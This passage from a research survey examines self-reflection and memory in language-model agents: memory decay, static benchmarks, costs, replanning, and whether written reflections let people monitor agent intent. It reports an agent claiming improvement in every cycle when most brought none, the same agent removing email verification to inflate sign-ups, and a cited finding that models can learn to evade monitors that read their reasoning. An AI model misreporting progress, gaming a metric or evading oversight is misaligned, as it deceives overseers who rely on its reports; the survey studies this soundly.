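Information can also be lost more gradually. In *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5.4 on 19 ARC-AGI problems, visual puzzles in which the solver infers a rule from examples. The model could solve all 19 without memory. They then had it write lessons from the correct solutions and revise them after each problem. After ten rounds, it solved only 52.6% of the same problems. When it instead wrote the lessons from all 19 solutions at once, it still solved every problem, even after 50 rounds. Both methods used the same solutions, so the repeated small updates caused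 the decline.

In a further test, Zhang and colleagues limited what GPT-5.4 could do at each update:

| What the model could do when updating its memory | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Rewrite old lessons | 43.2% |
| Only add lessons, with the old ones in view | 50.0% |
| Add and delete lessons, but not edit them | 64.0% |
| Only add lessons, with the old ones hidden | 70.0% |
| Keep the raw trajectories and write no lessons | 76.6% |

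Preventing edits added 6.8 points, and hiding the old lessons added another 20, so mistakes in old lessons seem to have spread to new ones even when the model couldn't change the old text. Zhang and colleagues also found that models merged problems of different types and dropped the conditions under which a lesson applied. In ALFWorld, for example, lessons from one type of chore misled the agent on a similar type that required an extra cleaning step.

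Stronger models had the same problem when they managed their own memory. GPT-5.5 scored 78% without memory. With memory, it peaked at 80% and fell to 68% after 400 steps. Claude Sonnet 5 rose from 40% to 58% and then fell to 48%, so it kept part of its gain. The highest of many measurements is partly luck, so the falls look larger than they were. Even so, GPT-5.5 ended 10 points below its score without memory.

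Raw trajectories usually did at least as well as written lessons in other tests too. On ALFWorld, GPT-5.4-mini solved 54% of tasks without memory, 90% with all the expert trajectories in its prompt, and between 58% and 85% with lessons that ACE and two other methods drew from the same trajectories. This fits the Python repair study, in which a written lesson did no better than the transcript. Lessons sometimes worked better, though. With Claude Haiku 4.5 on the tasks with everyday apps, for example, ACE did best. Keeping every trajectory in the prompt also becomes impractical after thousands of tasks, so long-running agents will probably still need to summarise.

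### Agents that mistake activity for progress

Building a memory from successes and failures requires a way to tell them apart. In the shopping tasks, the model that judged attempts for ReasoningBank was right 72.7% of the time, and Ouyang and colleagues found that results were similar across simulated judges with accuracies between 70% and 90%. This suggests that an imperfect judge may be good enough for a sequence of separate tasks. But in a long-running loop, each change builds on the last, and a wrong verdict can make a harmful change permanent.

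Park and Choi (2026), in *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?*, had a frontier model repeatedly edit the sign-up pages of a web app to attract more sign-ups. Simulated users provided the true count. Each run lasted six cycles, and the researchers varied only who decided whether to keep a change. These are averages over three runs, all starting from 33.3 sign-ups:

| Who decided | Highest count reached | Final count |
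|---|---|---|
| The agent itself | 95.0 | 76.7 |
| A stronger model that read the files and the changes | 100.0 | 86.7 |
| The count from the simulated users | 113.0 | 113.0 |

The agent claimed an improvement in all 54 cycles, but in 56% of them the count stayed the same or fell. When its own claims determined which changes to keep, it kept them all and gradually undid its early gains. The stronger model was more critical, but it still accepted 40% of the changes that brought no improvement and rejected 37.5% of the useful ones. Its reasons were often sensible. For example, it approved a new section with a list of benefits, but did not predict that the longer page would put off the simulated users.

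On a second task, success meant meeting a visible list of requirements, such as exactly three sign-up steps and 40 to 80 words of text. The stronger model made no mistakes on this task, while the agent still approved all its own changes. The stronger model's mistakes on the first task therefore came from lacking information about the users. The study is a small pilot with one agent model, and real people might not follow the fixed formula its simulated users did. The sign-up count can also mislead, since it rose when the agent removed email verification, a change the stronger model had rejected as a way to collect sign-ups from unverified addresses.

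### Can people monitor an agent by reading its reflections?

Shinn and colleagues suggested that people could monitor reflections to check an agent's intent, for example before it uses a tool. One argument for this is that a reflection goes into the prompt for the next trial, so it can influence what the agent does next, whereas an explanation given after an action can't have caused that action. In the tomato example, anyone who compared the notes with the task would have seen that the agent was pursuing the wrong goal.

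However, a note can affect behaviour in ways its text doesn't describe. In both the mug-and-lamp task and the question about *'Allo 'Allo!*, the agent succeeded while ignoring at least part of the advice in its note, so someone who had read only the notes would have expected it to act differently.

Comparing an agent's moves in identical positions, with and without its lessons, is a more reliable way to find out what a memory does. When Ban and colleagues did this in Gomoku, the lessons changed the move in 60 to 78% of positions, compared with 47% between two runs with an empty memory, so they had a real effect. The effect was mainly on whether moves were legal, but the study did not test whether a reader could have predicted this from the lessons.

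Models also seem to be poor at reporting what influenced them. Hu and colleagues (2026), as described by Ban and colleagues, altered or removed written skills in a model's prompt and compared the effect on its answers with the model's own account of what it had used. On mathematics problems, the consistency of these accounts never exceeded 0.43. Training may make the problem worse. Baker and colleagues (2025), cited by Park and Choi, found that a model can learn to evade a monitor that reads its reasoning. An agent rewarded for reassuring reflections could similarly learn to write them without changing its behaviour.

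A direct test of whether reflections can be used to monitor an agent's intent would start the same agent from the same state several times, with its reflection, without it, and with a reflection that gives the opposite advice. People who had read only the reflections would predict what the agent would do in each case. If they predicted no better than people who had read only the task, the reflections would be of little use for checking intent, even if they sounded sensible.

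## Why were these methods tested mainly on single agents in static settings?

To start the same agent several times from the same state, researchers must be able to reset its environment exactly. This is easy in a simulated house or a copy of a web shop, but not in a real shop or an environment where other agents are also learning. Nearly all the experiments on reflection described so far used one agent in an environment that changed only when the agent acted. This was true of the first tests in 2023 and is still true of most tests from 2026.

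### How similar are the test settings?

The table below compares the two best-known methods, one search method and six evaluations from 2026. *SELF-REFINE* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023) used seven tasks in which the model only had to produce a text or a program, so it had no environment to act in. The search method is LATS, from *Language Agent Tree Search Unifies Reasoning Acting and Planning in Language Models*. It tries several actions from the same point, scores the results, and goes back to the most promising point to continue. In *From Reflection to Co-Evolution* (November 2026), a model picks up to five important steps from a trajectory and writes a hint about each one for later trials. BenchTrace is the set of recorded episodes that Huang and colleagues used to measure the quality of reflections.

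| Method or evaluation | Tasks | Do other agents act? | Does the world change by itself? | Can researchers reset it? | What decides the score? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-Refine, 2023 | Writing, code, mathematics | No | No | Yes, the task text stays the same | Programs, known answers, people, GPT-4 |
| Reflexion, 2023 | ALFWorld, HotPotQA, programming, WebShop | No | No | Yes, to the start | Simulators, known answers, hidden tests |
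| LATS, 2023 | HotPotQA, programming, WebShop, mathematics | No | No | Yes, to any earlier step | Simulator, known answers, tests |
| *VRL-Bench*, 2026 | MiniWoB, WebShop, ALFWorld, HotPotQA | No | No, but MiniWoB gives a new instance each trial | Yes, to the start | Simulators, known answers |
| BenchTrace, 2026 | Text adventures, ALFWorld, grid world, science, shopping, travel | Scripted characters at most | Scripted events at most | Yes, to a recorded step | Task progress, repeated mistakes |
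| *From Reflection to Co-Evolution*, 2026 | ALFWorld, WebShop | No | No | Yes, to the start | Simulators |
| Python repairs, 2026 | 75 real faults | No | No | Yes, to the original code | Tests |
| DecompGym, 2026 | Optimisation programs | No | No | Yes | Best known answer, GPT-6 Astra as judge |
| Gomoku lessons, 2026 | Board game | Yes, a fixed program | No | Yes | Game result, a program that finds good moves |

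Only Gomoku has an opponent, and that opponent never learns. ALFWorld, HotPotQA, MiniWoB and WebShop are older than Reflexion but are still used in new work. *Recursive Self-Evolving Agents via Held-Out Selection* (2026), for example, relies on ALFWorld. One lesson its agent stored was never to repeat an action that had returned "Nothing happens". Three years earlier, Reflexion used a hand-written rule to detect similar behaviour.

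These nine rows are not a random sample, so they can't show what share of all experiments fits the pattern. Surveys describe the pattern but don't count how many experiments fit it. Zhu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) write in *Evolutionary Perspectives on the Evaluation of LLM-Based AI Agents* that early tests of self-reflection typically used static environments that the agent could enter repeatedly, and checked only whether the final answer became correct. The newer reflection tests in their survey mostly add better feedback. They list benchmarks with several agents, such as the cooking game Collab-Overcooked, under interaction rather than self-reflection. Multi-agent benchmarks were therefore available by mid-2025, but research on reflection seems to have made little use of them.

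Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *EvoArena*, come closest to counting how many agent benchmarks are static. They classify 12 other benchmarks by what changes in them, and seven have entirely fixed tasks. The other five refresh or generate tasks, change what a user wants or remembers, or let events happen while the agent works. But Xu and colleagues chose the 12 to contrast with their own benchmark, and most of them test agents in general rather than self-reflection or plan evaluation specifically.

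Several other papers support this. *The World Won't Stay Still* (2026) describes agent evaluations as mostly static, with fixed tools and data formats. Park and Choi observe that the literature on Reflexion and Self-Refine covers single tasks or short series of attempts. *The Silent Scholar Problem* (2025) calls the learning in Reflexion and similar methods private and isolated. Each paper proposes something to fill the gap, so its authors have a reason to emphasise it, but their descriptions match the table.

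### Exceptions

Agent-Pro (2024) has a model revise written strategies for blackjack and poker, so other players affect its results. Its developers compared it with a method they labelled Reflexion, but *VRL-Bench* points out that this version only had the model check its move before playing it. The model never reflected on a lost game, so the comparison provides little evidence about Reflexion itself.

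*LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Sun, Huang and Pompili, 2024) describes another early exception, in which a critic and a coordinator, both language models, helped several agents cooperate in a simulated home. The paper also lists ten multi-agent systems. Two of these, DyLAN and MetaGPT, were tested on ordinary benchmarks such as HumanEval, where several agents work on a problem that one agent could attempt alone.

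Other work does not assume that the next task is the same as the last. *Learn2Play Bench* (2026) has agents learn unfamiliar games through repeated attempts, then tests whether their knowledge transfers to new instances of a game. In *Training Language Agents to Learn from Experience* (2026), the agent gets one chance at each task in a batch it has not seen. A new instance is still static, because it does not change on its own once the agent has started. The faulty tools in Agent-Reflex are closer to a changing environment, since a tool can fail regardless of what the agent does.

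Some general agent benchmarks use changing environments. In τ²-bench, a simulated user can change the state of the system while talking to the agent, for example by clicking a button. In GAIA2, events happen while the agent is working. Neither benchmark was designed to test reflection.

### Three assumptions in the reflection loop

Reflexion only works if the agent can restart the same task. In WebShop, a reset undoes a wrong purchase. One agent bought the same sea salt in all six trials, which would have meant six orders for a real customer. LATS must also be able to return to points in the middle of a task. *VRL-Bench* calculates that LATS's published WebShop settings allow up to 30 × 15 × 5 = 2,250 candidate actions for one shopping request. The LATS paper limits itself to tasks "where reverting between iterations is feasible", and places ReAct and Reflexion in the same group.

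The loop also needs a way to score each trial. Shinn and colleagues considered some functions hard to test, such as random or parallel ones. A dynamic or shared world poses a similar problem, because the same program with the same input can give a different result depending on what else happened first. After a failed test, the model might then rewrite code that was correct. Scoring a team adds the problem of credit assignment between agents. If four agents share one score of "fail", none of them can tell from it whether its own actions were to blame.

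Finally, a lesson has to remain true until the agent uses it, as the note about the desk lamp did. *Empowering Real-World* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a study in which agents tended to copy what they had done in similar past tasks, so outdated memories could interfere with the current task. According to *EvoHarnessBench* (2026), existing tests of continual learning can detect when old experience becomes harmful because the tasks have changed, but not when it becomes outdated because the agent's tools have changed.

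### Which reasons did researchers give?

The need to return to earlier states is the clearest documented reason, because the LATS paper states it. Researchers also wanted to compare their results with earlier work, and this is well documented too. Following the ReAct paper, Shinn and colleagues used 134 ALFWorld environments and reused its worked examples. *VRL-Bench* uses 100 WebShop requests to match the scale of Reflexion and of ExpeL, a later method. *Increasing Resilience of Smart Home Agents* bases its evaluator on the one Reflexion used in ALFWorld. These choices are sensible because a new method is easier to judge on a familiar test, but together they keep the field on the tasks that the ReAct paper happened to use in 2022.

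Limits on prompt length may be one reason these methods were tested mainly on single agents. Shinn and colleagues say they limited Reflexion's notes to fit the prompt, but they don't explain why they used only one agent. It would probably have been hard to fit the messages and actions of three other agents into a 2023 model's prompt as well. Longer prompts have since removed this obstacle.

Another likely reason is that researchers must write a new answer key each time the test environment changes. Xu and colleagues turned 89 fixed computer-terminal tasks into chains of successive versions by producing 356 further versions. For each one, they had to revise the instructions, files, reference solution and tests, then check that the solution still passed. Four versions failed the checks. *EnvHarness* (2026), which alters existing environments to target an agent's weaknesses, leaves the original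 tasks unchanged so that their human-built verifiers still apply. A fixed benchmark avoids this work, though neither paper says that the work deterred earlier researchers.

Methods for agents that share an environment are also harder to design. Sun and colleagues wrote in 2024 that the step from one agent to several "is not trivial", because single-agent methods don't provide for coordination or communication, and an agent often can't see what the others did. Tang and colleagues put Reflexion on the third of five levels of agent development and cooperation between agents on the fourth. Many researchers may have wanted to get one agent working first.

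### What would a test with four agents cost?

Outcomes vary more when other agents or outside events affect them, so a single run tells researchers less. Suppose they try two methods on the same n tasks and run each task R times with each method. Let v be the average variance of the result when the same method repeats the same task. It is 0 if the result never changes and at most 0.25 for success or failure. If the runs are independent and one method has the same advantage on every task, the standard error of the difference between their success rates is

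√(2v / nR).

With 100 tasks and one run each, this is about 3 percentage points if v is 0.05, but 7 points if v is 0.25. Ten runs per task reduce the 7 points to about 2. Running 1,000 different tasks once each would be at least as good as running 100 tasks ten times, but someone would have to build the extra tasks. The number of runs grows quickly in a game of chance. Each time Agent-Pro expanded its search for a poker strategy, it tried eight candidates on two hands in 16 arrangements each, for a total of 256 plays.

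The cost example below assumes 100 tasks, six trials per task and 15 steps per trial, the limit *VRL-Bench* sets for WebShop. Each agent makes one model call per step. A call uses 4,000 tokens at an average price of $2.50 per million, so it costs one cent. The example assumes that no trial ends early, and it excludes the calls that write reflections. An agent-trial is one agent's part in one trial.

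| | One agent, one run | Four agents, ten runs |
|---|---|---|
| Agent-trials per method | 100 × 6 × 1 × 1 = 600 | 100 × 6 × 4 × 10 = 24,000 |
| Model calls per method | 9,000 | 360,000 |
| Cost per method | $90 | $3,600 |
| Cost of comparing reflection with plain retry | $180 | $7,200 |

The second test costs 40 times as much as the first because it uses four times as many agents and ten times as many runs. Static tests need repeated runs too, and some include them. *Recursive Self-Evolving Agents via Held-Out Selection*, for example, reports ALFWorld results from five runs with different random seeds. But agents that talk to each other also have to read each other's messages. If that doubled the length of their prompts, the comparison would cost $14,400.

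Stopping at the first success lowers the cost. *VRL-Bench* ran only 16,946 of a possible 66,600 trials, though this was partly because all its methods shared the same first trial. A similar reduction would cut the $7,200 to about $1,800. A well-funded laboratory could easily afford that, but a model ten times as expensive would raise it to $18,000, and a study usually compares several models and methods. Huang and colleagues ran GPT-4.1 on only two of BenchTrace's six tasks, citing a lack of funding. Cost is therefore a constraint for some groups, but it doesn't explain why so few have tried even a small experiment with two agents.

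### Do simple settings isolate the mechanism?

A good scientific reason for static tests is that they help researchers tell whether an agent's notes caused it to do better on its second trial. If the world has changed in the meantime, or another agent has become more helpful, the second trial may have been easier. The shared first trials in *VRL-Bench* and the recorded starting points in BenchTrace keep such differences out of the comparison.

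This is a reason to control the test conditions, but controlled conditions can still change. Researchers can script the changes so that every method meets the same events at the same times, or use opponents with fixed strategies, as in the Gomoku experiment. Xu and colleagues keep each version of a task fixed while the agent works on it and change the task only between versions, so they can still compare agents on equal terms. Control is much harder when the other agents are learning too, because their behaviour then depends on what the tested agent does.

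A static test also leaves out part of what it would take to predict performance elsewhere. Suppose that notes raise the success rate by G points when nothing relevant has changed since the agent wrote them, and lower it by H points when something has. If a is the share of trials in which nothing relevant has changed, the average effect is

aG − (1 − a)H.

In a static test, an agent's notes never go out of date, so the test measures how much valid notes help but not how much outdated ones hurt. Suppose a valid note adds 16 points, Reflexion's best result on WebShop in *VRL-Bench*. If an outdated note lowers the score by 4 points, notes help on average as long as they are still valid more than 20% of the time, but if it lowers the score by 48 points, that threshold rises to 75%. An agent that checks whether a note still applies and an agent that follows it blindly could get the same score in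 ALFWorld, and the careful one might look slightly worse because checking takes extra steps.

Static tests can't show whether an agent can tell its own mistakes from bad luck or someone else's interference, because only the agent acts in them. They also can't show how much an agent's performance suffers when its surroundings change while it reflects, as they would in traffic. In ALFWorld, nothing changes while the model writes its reflection.

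Static tests don't necessarily exaggerate the value of reflection. Resets also help the agent without memory, and in ALFWorld they let it nearly catch up after six trials. Where attempts are expensive or can't be undone, an agent can't rely on retrying, so a correct lesson from one failure could be more useful than it is in ALFWorld.

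## Does reflection still help when the world changes during the task?

A note about a past failure is useful only if the failure had a lasting cause and the agent gets another chance before that cause changes. ALFWorld's resets guarantee both, but most real tasks guarantee neither. Suppose an agent drives parcels across a town every morning. The short route takes 20 minutes when it is open and 50 when it is blocked, which happens on 30% of days. The long route always takes 35 minutes. The agent meets a blocked day and writes "never take this route". Four features of the world can make this note useless or harmful, even if the agent is the only one making decisions:

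| Feature of the world | Example on the route | Step of the reflection loop that it disrupts |
|---|---|---|
| Random outcomes | The road happens to be blocked that day | Diagnosis, because a good plan can fail by chance |
| Rules that shift between trials | A new bridge ends the blockages | Reuse of the note, which was right but has gone out of date |
| Events while the agent is thinking | Traffic fills the detour while the agent works it out | Choice of the next action, which fits a situation that has passed |
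| No restart | The parcel is late and the customer has left | Reset, because there is no second trial for the note to improve |

To tell whether reflection caused an agent's high score in a changing world, researchers have to compare the same agent with and without reflection. Few studies of changing worlds make this comparison.

### Telling bad luck from a bad plan

On average, the short route takes 0.7 × 20 + 0.3 × 50 = 29 minutes, so an agent that follows its note loses six minutes a day. It can't discover the mistake because it no longer uses the road. The chance of at least one blocked day in ten is 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or 97%, so nearly every agent that reacts this way to its first blocked day will stop using the road within ten days.

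To work out what the agent should have concluded, suppose the route is either good, with blockages on 30% of days, or bad, with blockages on 70% of days and an average time of 41 minutes. If both are equally likely at first, each blocked day multiplies the odds that the route is bad by 0.7/0.3, and each open day divides them by the same number. After b blocked days and o open days, the odds are

(7/3)^(b − o).

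One blocked day gives odds of 7 to 3, or a 70% probability, that the route is bad. That is enough to suspect the route but not enough to rule it out permanently. To be at least 95% sure either way, the agent needs to see four more blocked days than clear ones, or the reverse, which takes about nine days on average. The starting odds also matter, because if only one route in ten is bad, a single blocked day raises the probability from 10% to just 21%.

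*Toward Efficient Exploration by Large Language Model Agents* (Arumugam and Griffiths, 2025) tested Reflexion on a task with the same trap. In a small version of RiverSwim, the agent starts at the downstream end of a river with three positions and gets six moves per episode. Swimming downstream always works and earns 0.005 at the starting point. Swimming upstream succeeds only 35% of the time, and the agent sometimes slips back, but the far end offers a reward of 1. An agent that always swims upstream fails to reach the far end in more than a third of episodes, but on average it still earns far more than the 0.03 available from six moves downstream.

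The Reflexion agent gave up after failed attempts to swim upstream and settled for the small reward. Replacing GPT-4o with o1-mini, an early reasoning model, made little difference. An agent that kept its earlier episodes in the prompt and wrote no reflections found the best strategy in just over 25% of 40 runs, though it settled for the small reward in 60%. The comparison didn't include a Reflexion agent with its notes removed, so it doesn't show how much harm the notes did. Reflexion also did worse than the researchers' own method at guessing a three-digit code, where nothing was random, so randomness wasn't its only problem. In its early notes, the agent encouraged itself to try new digits but didn't explain how to choose them.

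Posterior sampling, the method that worked, records the agent's uncertainty instead of a verdict. After each episode, one model call updates a text that describes what the agent knows and how sure it is, including counts of past outcomes. A second call draws one plausible hypothesis about the world from this text, and a third chooses actions as if that hypothesis were true. With o1-mini, the method did about as well on the small river as the classic algorithm it imitates, but o1-mini had trouble planning on a larger river. With GPT-4o, the method failed because the model couldn't keep track of the long record.

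In the delivery example, an agent using posterior sampling might try the short route again after finding it blocked. Suppose the agent initially considers every frequency of blockages equally likely. After one blocked day, the probability that the true frequency is below x is x². The short route is the better choice whenever the frequency is below 50%, so the agent would try it again the next morning with probability 0.5², or 25%.

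An agent can also wait to draw a lesson until it has seen more attempts. In *Hierarchical Experimentalist Agents* by Chandra, Dhanuka and colleagues (2026), a model compares batches of successful and failed attempts at physics puzzles before it writes advice. Each piece of advice carries a score and a list of the puzzles that support it. Advice from easier puzzles raised success on a harder catapult puzzle from 11% to 44%. After collecting advice on the two hardest levels, GPT-6 Astra reached 100% and 76% success on them. The agent could rerun these puzzles at will and nothing in them changed by itself, so they don't test the method in a random world. But the method does record how many cases support a lesson, which the note about the road did not.

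### Faulty tools

Tools that sometimes fail are a common source of randomness for software agents. Dong and colleagues compared the same small model, Qwen3-8B, with and without Reflexion on two sets of tool-use tasks. They ran the tasks normally, with tools that returned errors, and with simulated users who behaved confusingly:

| Tasks and conditions | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-8B with Reflexion |
|---|---|---|
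| τ²-bench, normal | 26.2 | 34.5 |
| τ²-bench, faulty tools | 14.1 | 17.2 |
| τ²-bench, confusing users | 26.2 | 29.3 |
| VitaBench, normal | 11.4 | 6.8 |
| VitaBench, faulty tools | 3.3 | 7.8 |
| VitaBench, confusing users | 5.5 | 0.2 |

On τ²-bench, Reflexion's advantage shrank from 8.3 points to 3.1 under either kind of disturbance. VitaBench shows no clear pattern, with one gain and two losses of similar size. Averaged over the disturbed conditions, the plain model scored 12.3, 1.4 points below Reflexion. Dong and colleagues suggest that the gains are so small because the model that failed also writes the critique, so it rarely challenges a tool result that looks normal but is wrong.

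Training with faulty tools helped much more. NoisyAgent, a version of the same model trained under disturbances with only a score as feedback, reached 25.9. Agent-Reflex, which also trained on examples of reflection, scored about three points higher. Even GPT-5.2 fell from 81 to 61 on τ²-bench when the tools were faulty.

### When the rules shift between trials

A lesson can also be correct when the agent writes it and become false later. Suppose the relevant rule has a 5% chance of changing before each trial. After k trials, the lesson still holds with probability 0.95ᵏ, which falls below half after 14 trials. In the earlier example of a harmful outdated note, following notes was better than ignoring them only if they were valid more than 75% of the time. At that threshold, the agent should stop relying on the lesson after five trials, unless it can check whether the lesson still applies.

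This conflicts with the advice for random outcomes. The driver needed about nine days to tell a good route from a bad one, but with a 5% chance of change per day, the route has a 37% chance of changing within those nine days. An agent that waits for solid evidence will react slowly to real changes, while one that reacts quickly will often mistake bad luck for a change. An agent can reduce this problem by giving recent days more weight and occasionally retesting the route it has rejected.

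Reflection methods seldom include such tests. The survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) describes them as "strong on update and weak on validate", because they permanently store lessons based only on the agent's own judgement of a trajectory. Checking lessons before storing them would catch some false ones, but not those that become false later.

There is little experimental evidence on this problem. *Self-Emergence Agent Architecture* (2026) reports a test in which 150 simulated agents each settled into a preferred state over 300 steps. The researchers then reversed the payoff of that state, and all 150 agents moved to a different one after a median of 152 steps. In a control group that received the same signal but couldn't use it to change their behaviour, the share of time in the old state fell only from 40% to 25%. The design largely guaranteed this difference, since the control agents had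 no means of adapting. The agents also didn't use Reflexion, so the test doesn't show whether written notes help or hinder when the rules reverse.

### AdaPlanner: repairing a plan without starting again

If an agent can't restart a task, it has to use what it learns while the trial is still running. *AdaPlanner*, a method from 2023, shows how this can work. Sun, Zhuang and colleagues (2023), in *AdaPlanner*, describe the following procedure for a household task such as putting clean lettuce on a dining table:

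1. The model writes the plan as a short Python program, divided into numbered subgoals: find the lettuce, take it, clean it, and put it on the table.
2. Each subgoal ends with an assertion, a line of code that checks whether the expected result has occurred. After the second subgoal, for example, the agent should be holding the lettuce.
3. The harness runs the program. If an observation fits the plan, the program can ask the model to extract a detail from it, such as which lettuce is on the counter.
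4. If an assertion fails, the harness stops the program and reports where the agent is, what it is holding, and its last three interactions.
5. The model rewrites the whole plan and chooses the subgoal from which to continue.
6. The harness runs the new program from that point, leaving the world as it is.

In the lettuce task, the agent tried to clean the lettuce without being at a sink. The model added a trip to the sink and continued from the third step. A Reflexion agent would have failed the trial, written a note about needing a sink, and started again with the kitchen reset.

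Replanning requires a simpler diagnosis than reflection. A driver who meets a blocked road only has to find another way from the present position. The driver doesn't have to decide whether to use the road tomorrow, which is the question that led to the false lesson. However, replanning alone teaches the driver nothing for the next day. AdaPlanner therefore also stores successful plans, but keeps one only if adding it to the prompt improves results on other attempts. Reflexion doesn't test its notes this way.

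On the 134 ALFWorld tasks, AdaPlanner solved 123 with GPT-3, while Reflexion solved 118 with a combination of GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. With GPT-3.5 alone, AdaPlanner solved 108 and Reflexion 71. AdaPlanner's success rate also rose with each round of replanning, but the format of its plans seems to have mattered at least as much. When Sun and colleagues had it write plans in ordinary language instead of code, its success rate with GPT-3.5 fell from 81% to 46%, below Reflexion's 53%.

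ALFWorld is static, so these results show that replanning can repair a plan based on wrong assumptions, but not that it can adapt when the world changes during the task. The assertions also check only what the model predicted, and only at the end of a subgoal. If someone took the lettuce's plate away in the meantime, the program would detect this only if a later assertion checked the plate.

*Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (2026) takes a different approach, giving the agent a tool that returns the environment and the recent history to an earlier checkpoint. Before rolling back, the model extracts a lesson from the steps being undone and stores it outside the checkpoint, so the rollback doesn't erase it. This suits work in a software sandbox, where the harness can save and restore files. Rollback can't undo a sent email or a delivered parcel, so agents still need to be able to recover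 from the situation as it stands.

### Replanning on live websites

Real websites often differ from what an agent expects. In *Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?*, Aghzal, Stein and Yao (2026) gave agents 104 tasks on live sites, such as finding a shop's opening hours and setting that shop as the home store. A model wrote a plan, carried out each subgoal with clicks and other actions, and checked whether the subgoal had succeeded. If a subgoal failed repeatedly, the agent could replan once, either by continuing from the last successful subgoal or by writing a new plan.

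With GPT-5 nano, a small model, one round of replanning substantially raised both the share of subgoals completed and the share of tasks solved. But the new plans were less like those of human experts. For plans in ordinary language, the share of expert steps with an exact match fell from 60.6% to 56.1%. After seeing the site, the model apparently wrote plans that were easier to carry out, even if a person would have organised the task differently. Resemblance to a reference plan may therefore be a poor measure of a revised plan's quality.

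Aghzal and colleagues compared the same agent before and after replanning, which also gave it extra attempts. They didn't test an agent that used those attempts to repeat its old plan. Their results suggest that planning wasn't the main obstacle. Even with plans based on expert annotations, GPT-5 nano solved only 36.4% of tasks, Claude Haiku 4.5 solved 29.2% and Gemini 2.5 Flash solved 17.3%. About a third of GPT-5 nano's actions changed nothing on the page. Gemini 2.5 Flash, which was worst at carrying out subgoals, gained little from replanning.

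### Does reflecting during a trial help in a smart home?

Some agents write reflections during a trial. The agents in *Increasing Resilience of Smart Home Agents* controlled lights, heating and other devices. After each action, an evaluator looked for confused reasoning or repeated errors, and if it found either, the model wrote a note for its next step. The study also included plain ReAct agents, so it is a fairly direct test of what reflection added.

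The scores below measure how well the agent's commands matched the correct ones, from 0 to 100. The first test had 250 requests that involved several devices. The second had 25 cases of failure, such as power cuts, disconnected services and sensors that disagreed:

| Model | Several devices, ReAct | Several devices, Reflexion | Failures, ReAct | Failures, Reflexion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 85.4 | 85.0 | 42.3 | 47.1 |
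| GPT-5 mini | 85.3 | 84.7 | 44.7 | 44.4 |
| Grok 4.1 | 88.0 | 87.8 | 48.6 | 46.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 77.7 | 76.6 | 46.6 | 41.1 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 45.4 | 44.6 | 41.3 | 41.6 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 27.7 | 28.8 | 37.6 | 33.2 |

Reflection changed the first set of scores by about one point at most, usually downwards. On the failure cases, it raised two scores and lowered four. With only 25 cases, each of those scores has a margin of error of 5 to 10 points, so the differences could be due to chance. *Increasing Resilience of Smart Home Agents* recommends using agents to respond to failures, but its evidence for adding reflection to them is weak.

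The published algorithm may also trigger too many reflections. It scores each step 0 if bad and 1 if good, then multiplies the scores of all steps so far. After one bad step, the product stays at zero, so the model writes a new reflection after every later action, even a correct one. Because the memory holds only three reflections, the new ones would soon push out the one that described the original problem.

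### AdaPlanBench: revising under one objection after another

A plan can also fail because the agent learns the requirements one at a time. *AdaPlanBench* (Liu, Qian and colleagues, 2026) contains 307 household tasks with hidden constraints, about 20 on what is available in the home and 22 on what the user likes. In one task, the agent has to remove wrinkles from a suit. If it proposes ironing, it may learn that there is no iron, or that the user worries about tools that produce high heat. It then revises and resubmits the plan. The task is static because the constraints exist from the start, but each constraint looks new to the agent when a rejection reveals it.

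GPT-5 solved 67.8% of tasks, the most of the ten models. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved only 34.5%, although 91.2% of its attempts ended in a plan that broke no constraint. The models used as judges often rated its plans as unable to complete the task.

Liu and colleagues then varied the help that four of the models received. In one experiment, at each turn the harness repeated every constraint revealed so far. This usually raised the share of valid plans by 5 to 15 points. But for three of the four models it raised the share of tasks solved by less than three points, so forgetting constraints was only a small part of the problem.

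In the other experiment, judges criticised failed plans on criteria such as safety and physical plausibility, and the model could revise each one up to six more times. About 10% more tasks succeeded, but the share of plans that respected all constraints fell by roughly 40 percentage points for the two open models and 20 for the two proprietary ones. The models fixed the fault the judges had just criticised but broke constraints that earlier versions had met. Any agent that revises its plan repeatedly during a trial runs this risk. Checking each revision against a list of assertions that covers earlier requirements as well as the latest one would be a sensible safeguard.

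### How much does thinking cost when events don't wait?

In all the experiments described so far, the agent had unlimited time to think before acting. *Real-Time Reasoning Agents in Evolving Environments* (Wen, Ye and colleagues, 2025) limited that time in versions of three video games, in which the player crosses a busy road, steers a growing snake, or cooks with a scripted partner. The game advanced each time the agent produced a fixed number of tokens, whether or not it had chosen an action.

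A planning agent based on DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, scored 0.92 out of 1 on average when it had 32,000 tokens per step and 0.05 when it had 4,000. In one game of Snake, it planned from the snake's original position while the snake kept moving, then followed the outdated plan into a wall. An agent based on DeepSeek-V3, which answers without long reasoning, kept up with the game, but its score fell from 0.89 to 0.15 as the games became harder. The best compromise, AgileThinker, ran both models at once. R1 kept planning while V3 chose each move from the latest position and whatever R1 had written so far. AgileThinker's score fell from 0.90 to 0.58 as time pressure increased.

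Froger, Andrews and colleagues (2026), in *Gaia2*, found the same cost in office-like tasks on a simulated smartphone. The clock runs while the model generates text, and messages can arrive at any time. In one task, the agent asks colleagues who should order a cab and has to order it itself if nobody answers within three minutes. GPT-5 was better at long sequences of actions when it reasoned more, but worse at meeting deadlines:

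| GPT-5's reasoning effort | Long sequences of actions | Tasks with deadlines |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | 31.9% | 5.2% |
| Low | 52.7% | 2.3% |
| High | 69.2% | 0.0% |

To find out how much of this was due to delay, Froger and colleagues stopped the clock while the model was generating. GPT-5's score at high effort then rose from 0.0% to 34.4% on the deadline tasks, and Claude Sonnet 4's rose from 8.1% to 26.7%. The models could solve many of these tasks but had taken too long. Most attempts still failed with the clock stopped, and some tasks required several actions at nearly the same moment, which the agent loop couldn't perform.

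*Gaia2* also has tasks in which the agent must respond to a change, such as a friend proposing a new time for an appointment. Claude Sonnet 4 did best on these, scoring 42.1% with extended thinking and 38.1% without it. The models date from 2025, so the best models of late 2026 would probably score higher. Every agent used a ReAct loop without a separate reflection step, so these scores are evidence about thinking time, not about reflection on failures.

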